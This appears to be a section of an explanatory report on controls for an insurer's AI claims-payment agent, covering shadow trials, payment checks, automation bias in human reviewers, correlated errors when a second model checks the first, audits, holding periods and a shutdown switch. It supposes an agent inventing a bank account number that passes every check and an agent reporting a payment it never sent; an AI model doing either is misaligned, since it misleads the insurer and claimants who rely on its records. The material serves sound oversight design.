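The insurer can also run the new model beside the old process for a few weeks, recording what the model would have paid without paying it. This exposes the model to kinds of claim that nobody thought to put in the test set. Staff usually check only the claims on which the two processes differ, so they miss errors that both make. The trial may also miss rare errors. If the model picks no wrong bank account in 1,000 trial claims, the true error rate could still be 0.3%, or 150 payments a month for an insurer with 50,000 claims a month. And because the model pays nothing during the trial, the insurer can't see how an agent behaves when the payment interface returns an error.

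### Checks on the proposed payment

Ordinary code can do most of the next checks. A format check rejects an account number with a missing digit. If a $1,840 invoice has a $500 deductible, a total check calculates that $1,340 is due and stops a payment of $1,840.

The check on totals should require an exact match. Khatchadourian and Franco accept database totals within 5% of the known figure, a margin based on what auditors treat as material. That may suit a company's annual accounts, but an insurer that pays out $20 million a month could pass with a $1 million error, equal to 2,500 average payments.

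Firms that buy goods match the supplier's invoice against their purchase order and the delivery receipt, so they don't pay for anything nobody ordered or received. The insurer didn't order the plumber's work, so it has to use other checks, such as looking at photographs of the repair or phoning the plumber.

The system should also check the policy again, in case the terms have changed since the agent read them. *EnvOS* (2026) tested a version of this with agents that approve insurance claims. In some runs, the screen showed the current policy record again just before approval. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on all ten claims without this step and succeeded on five with it. This result is encouraging but inconclusive, because five changed outcomes are too few to pass the usual 5% significance test, even if all are improvements. The same step did raise Claude Sonnet 5's success rate in a separate experiment.

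An invented bank account number can pass all of these checks. Suppose the policyholder leaves the account field blank, and the agent that updates the claim record fills in a made-up ten-digit number and the code of a real bank. The number has the right length, the amount is correct, the plumber confirms the invoice, the policy covers the damage, and the payment program finds the same account number in the record. To discover the error, the insurer has to compare the number with something the agent didn't write, such as the original claim form, the account the policyholder pays premiums from, or the bank's record of who holds the account.

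In payee verification, the bank compares the name on the payment with the name on the account, which stops most payments to strangers. It also stops some genuine payments, for example when a customer's insurance policy is under Elizabeth and her bank account is under Liz.

Amount limits cap the loss from each error, but they don't detect errors. A $5,000 limit stops a payment of $13,400 and lets one of $1,840 through. An agent can make many small payments, so the insurer also needs a limit on the daily total.

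The remaining check guards against duplicate payments. Ordinary code builds a key from the claim number and the purpose of the payment, and attaches it to the request. If the payment service receives the same key again, it returns the result of the first request instead of sending more money. An agent that wrongly treats a payment as failed can therefore retry it safely. This works only if the key stays the same on each attempt, so the agent shouldn't be allowed to make it up.

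### What human reviewers catch

People who review a model's output catch some kinds of error much better than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. The workers accepted 18% of the figures with altered digits, 23% of those taken from the wrong cell of the table, and 69% of those that broke the written rules on what to count. Claims reviewers with the invoice in front of them may likewise notice a wrong digit but miss a repair that the policy no longer covers.

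If reviewers catch only 31% of the errors, each review prevents much less loss, so fewer claims are worth reviewing. The cut-off for paying automatically, calculated earlier as 3%, rises to nearly 10%.

In Beck and colleagues' study, half the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong, so their overall accuracy did not fall. An insurer that makes staff justify every override, but not every approval, should therefore expect fewer overrides. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference, though it was only £0.75. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

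Professionals also follow bad advice. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave difficult questions about SNAP, the US food assistance program, to 125 caseworkers at charities that help people apply for it. Some caseworkers saw no suggestions, while others saw chatbot suggestions whose accuracy the researchers had set at between 53% and 100%. On the questions that allow a direct comparison, caseworkers were right 38% of the time without help, 73% with a correct suggestion and 19% with a wrong one. Their opinion of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy.

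These figures imply that suggestions help on average if more than about 36% of them are right. But on easy questions, caseworkers were right 75% of the time unaided and only 30% of the time when shown a wrong suggestion, so the chatbot has to be right about 81% of the time to avoid lowering their accuracy. That estimate is rough because it comes from only four questions. For comparison, the best model scored 77% in October on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a separate test of SNAP support. An insurer would probably gain more by showing suggestions on claims its staff find hard than on routine ones.

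### Workload, explanations and expertise

The evidence is mixed on whether busy reviewers approve more errors. Researchers call the habit of accepting a machine's output too readily automation bias, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, finds earlier work inconclusive on whether time pressure makes it worse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers who took longer accepted fewer wrong figures, but they chose their own pace, so the slower workers may simply have been more careful people.

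Experiments may also miss the worst effect of a heavy workload, which is that reviewers stop checking individual cases. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* describes staff at health insurers who study the complex cases and then approve the rest as a batch. The article gives no figures and comes from CureIS Healthcare, a company with an interest in the subject, but the account is plausible. A reviewer who approves 200 claims with one click will catch almost no errors, even if they are good at checking claims individually.

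Explanations of an AI's advice don't reliably help people find its errors. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made participants follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy still rose, because most of the advice was right. Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications. When the two agreed, people followed the advice more, although the study was designed so that agreement did not predict whether the advice was right. An insurer that displays "invoice and photographs agree" may make its reviewers follow the AI's advice more often without making them better at spotting a wrong claim.

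Pointing reviewers to the evidence works better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that checks debt-collection cases against legal requirements and highlights the relevant passages in the court files. In a trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. The students had more time than court staff do. An equivalent tool for invoices would show the extracted amount next to the part of the page it came from.

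*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias in studies of experts doing their own work than in studies of online workers judging unfamiliar matters. This is a fair reason to discount the emissions and used-car results, but expertise doesn't remove the problem, since the SNAP caseworkers had four years' experience on average. In a field study of accounting described by Stanford's business school, senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept entries, even those the software had marked as uncertain. Flagging payments may therefore achieve little if they are sent to the cheapest reviewers.

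### How well people do without AI

People working unaided also make many mistakes. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases that a Los Angeles court had decided without hearing from the debtor. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each such case. The auditors found that 4% of the judgments should never have been made and that 10% should have been for smaller amounts. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 44% of SNAP denials are wrong.

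High human error rates don't show that adding AI would lower them. Magesh and colleagues tested a language model with Colorado's unemployment agency, where staff have to question claimants and employers about why a job ended. The model suggested topics and drafted questions, and a quality team graded the results. Staff liked the system, but those who worked without it in the same trial did just as well and just as fast. Both groups did much better work than in the agency's past cases, perhaps because people take more care in a trial or have fewer interruptions.

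An insurer that compares this year's AI-assisted errors with last year's errors needs a control group, or it could easily credit the software with an improvement it didn't cause. Other results don't favour combining people and AI by default either. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

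### A second model as checker

A second model is cheaper than a person, but it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when comparing models from different companies. If an insurer pays whenever two models agree, most of the errors they share could go undetected.

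Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

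n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 · 0.56) ≈ 1.4

So the insurer would pay for three opinions but get the statistical value of about one and a half independent ones. At this correlation, the two checkers in the earlier example, which each miss 10% of errors, would together miss 6.0%, compared with 1% if they were independent.

Small open models shared far fewer errors with the leading ones, with an average correlation of 0.07, but they were right only 66% of the time. If the insurer's first model is wrong on 8% of claims, these figures imply that a second leading model would make an error on the same claim in 4.8% of all claims, and a small model in 3.6%. The small model would therefore miss fewer of the first model's errors, but it would also contradict a correct decision on about 30% of claims, compared with 3% for the leading model. At 50,000 claims a month, that is around 15,000 false alarms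 instead of 1,600.

These correlations come from exam questions and general judgements about text, so an insurer would have to measure its own from audited errors. Switching to another type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, the model that returns probabilities instead of text. A bank's check of the account holder's name is much simpler than any of these models, but there is no reason to expect it to fail on the same claims.

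### After the money has left

Reconciling the ledger with the bank statement reveals a payment sent twice, or one that an agent reported but never sent. It doesn't reveal the invented account number, because the ledger and the statement both show $1,340 going to that account.

Random audits can find such errors if the auditors go back to the claim form, but the audits may come late. Magesh and colleagues mention that official teams audit a random sample of unemployment decisions every quarter. If an insurer also audited quarterly, a fault that caused 500 extra wrong payments a month could cause 1,500 before the next audit.

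A holding period gives the insurer time to cancel a payment instead of having to recover it. If the insurer waits two days and sends the policyholder the amount and the last four digits of the account, the policyholder can independently check both and knows what they should be. With $20 million in payments a month, about $1.3 million would be waiting at any time. The insurer could easily choose too long a delay, because it earns interest on that money while the claimant may already have paid a plumber. Holding only large payments and payments to new accounts would spare most claimants the wait.

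When an alarm goes off, the insurer needs a way to stop automatic payments at once. The switch should be in the payment system, where it works even if the agent fails to follow instructions. It also has to cancel payments already in the queue. Claims will keep arriving at about 1,700 a day, and deciding them by hand at four minutes each would take 14 people. A firm that has let those staff go will be reluctant to shut down the system, even though it still can.

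Records are easier to reverse than payments. Restoring yesterday's database would erase every correct change made since, so accountants usually post a new entry that cancels the wrong one and leave both visible. If the insurer paid $1,840 for the burst pipe, which was $500 too much, it records the excess as a debt and asks for it back. The ledger is then correct even if the insurer never recovers the money. If the insurer wrongly refused a claim, it can pay with interest once it learns of the error. In both cases, it also has to correct anything the wrong entry affected, such as next year's premium.

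The hardest part of reversing an error is often finding everyone else it affected. To do that, the insurer needs to have kept the documents, the rules in force, the model version, the output and the name of the person who approved it for each claim. Knight says most health insurers can show that somebody looked at a decision, but far fewer can show the data and rules behind it at the time. Khatchadourian and Franco's logging system records which version of each document the model used, so auditors can replay a decision months later. If a faulty version of the model ran for one day and the insurer had recorded which claims it handled, staff could review just that day's 1,700 claims for about $10,000, at $6 each. Without that record, they might have to review the whole month's claims for $300,000.

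Some errors will surface only when a customer complains, and the content of the insurer's letter affects whether the customer can spot them. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* describes an experiment in which consumers tried to spot errors in credit decisions. Listing the data the algorithm used made wrong data harder to spot but flawed reasoning easier to challenge, according to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*. A longer letter is therefore not always better, and an insurer should test letters containing planted errors on customers to see whether they notice.

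### Evidence and costs

Only some of these controls have measured effects. The others rest on accounting practice, on supervisors' judgement or simply on how the code works.

| Control | Basis | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility gate | Small trial with 25 prompts | Repeated testing; delayed upgrades |
| Running beside the old process | Engineering practice | Two systems at once; staff to compare them |
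| Format, total, limit and duplicate checks | Certain to stop what they cover, if coded correctly | Keeping the rules up to date |
| Matching documents and verifying the payee | Accounting and banking practice | Queries; genuine payments held up |
| Showing an agent the current policy | Two small experiments, one inconclusive | Little |
| Human review | Randomised experiments with mixed results | Labour and delay |
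| Second model | Measured error correlations, though not on claims | False alarms |
| Reconciliation and reversal | Accounting practice | Staff time; money never recovered |
| Random audit | Sampling theory and official audits | Labour |
| Holding periods and shutdown | Practice and supervisors' judgement | Delay for claimants |

Evidence from practice isn't necessarily weaker than evidence from trials. It doesn't take a randomised trial to show that a $5,000 limit stops a payment of $13,400. But there is no measurement of how much money these controls save once staff have learned to work around them, for example by splitting a large payment in two.

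Wrongly stopped payments add up across checks. If six checks each wrongly stop 1% of good payments, independently of one another, about 5.9% of good payments will be stopped at least once. That is about 2,900 a month, and releasing them at $6 each costs the insurer more than $17,000. Reviewing all 50,000 claims a month would take 21 full-time staff at four minutes per claim. Worledge and colleagues' research assistants took 14.1 minutes to check a debt case properly, and at that pace the insurer would need 73 staff.

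Targeting the reviews can cut this cost. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated two ways for US states to check benefits before paying them. In one, a predictive model ranks cases by risk and staff search the riskiest for errors. In the other, a language model also flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip. Ranking alone cost about seven times as much as using both, and using both remained cheaper under a wide range of assumptions.

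No state has yet shown that a language model can do this, and the estimated benefit depends heavily on the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumes that 80% of the flags are right, that a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag and that 80% of the real errors get corrected. Each correction would then take about 8 minutes of review. If only one flag in eight were right, as in the earlier calculation for an insurer with few hallucinations, each correction would take 50 minutes. The flags also can't reveal income from a job that the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file would contradict the application. State auditors find such errors by interviewing a random sample of households again and collecting new information.
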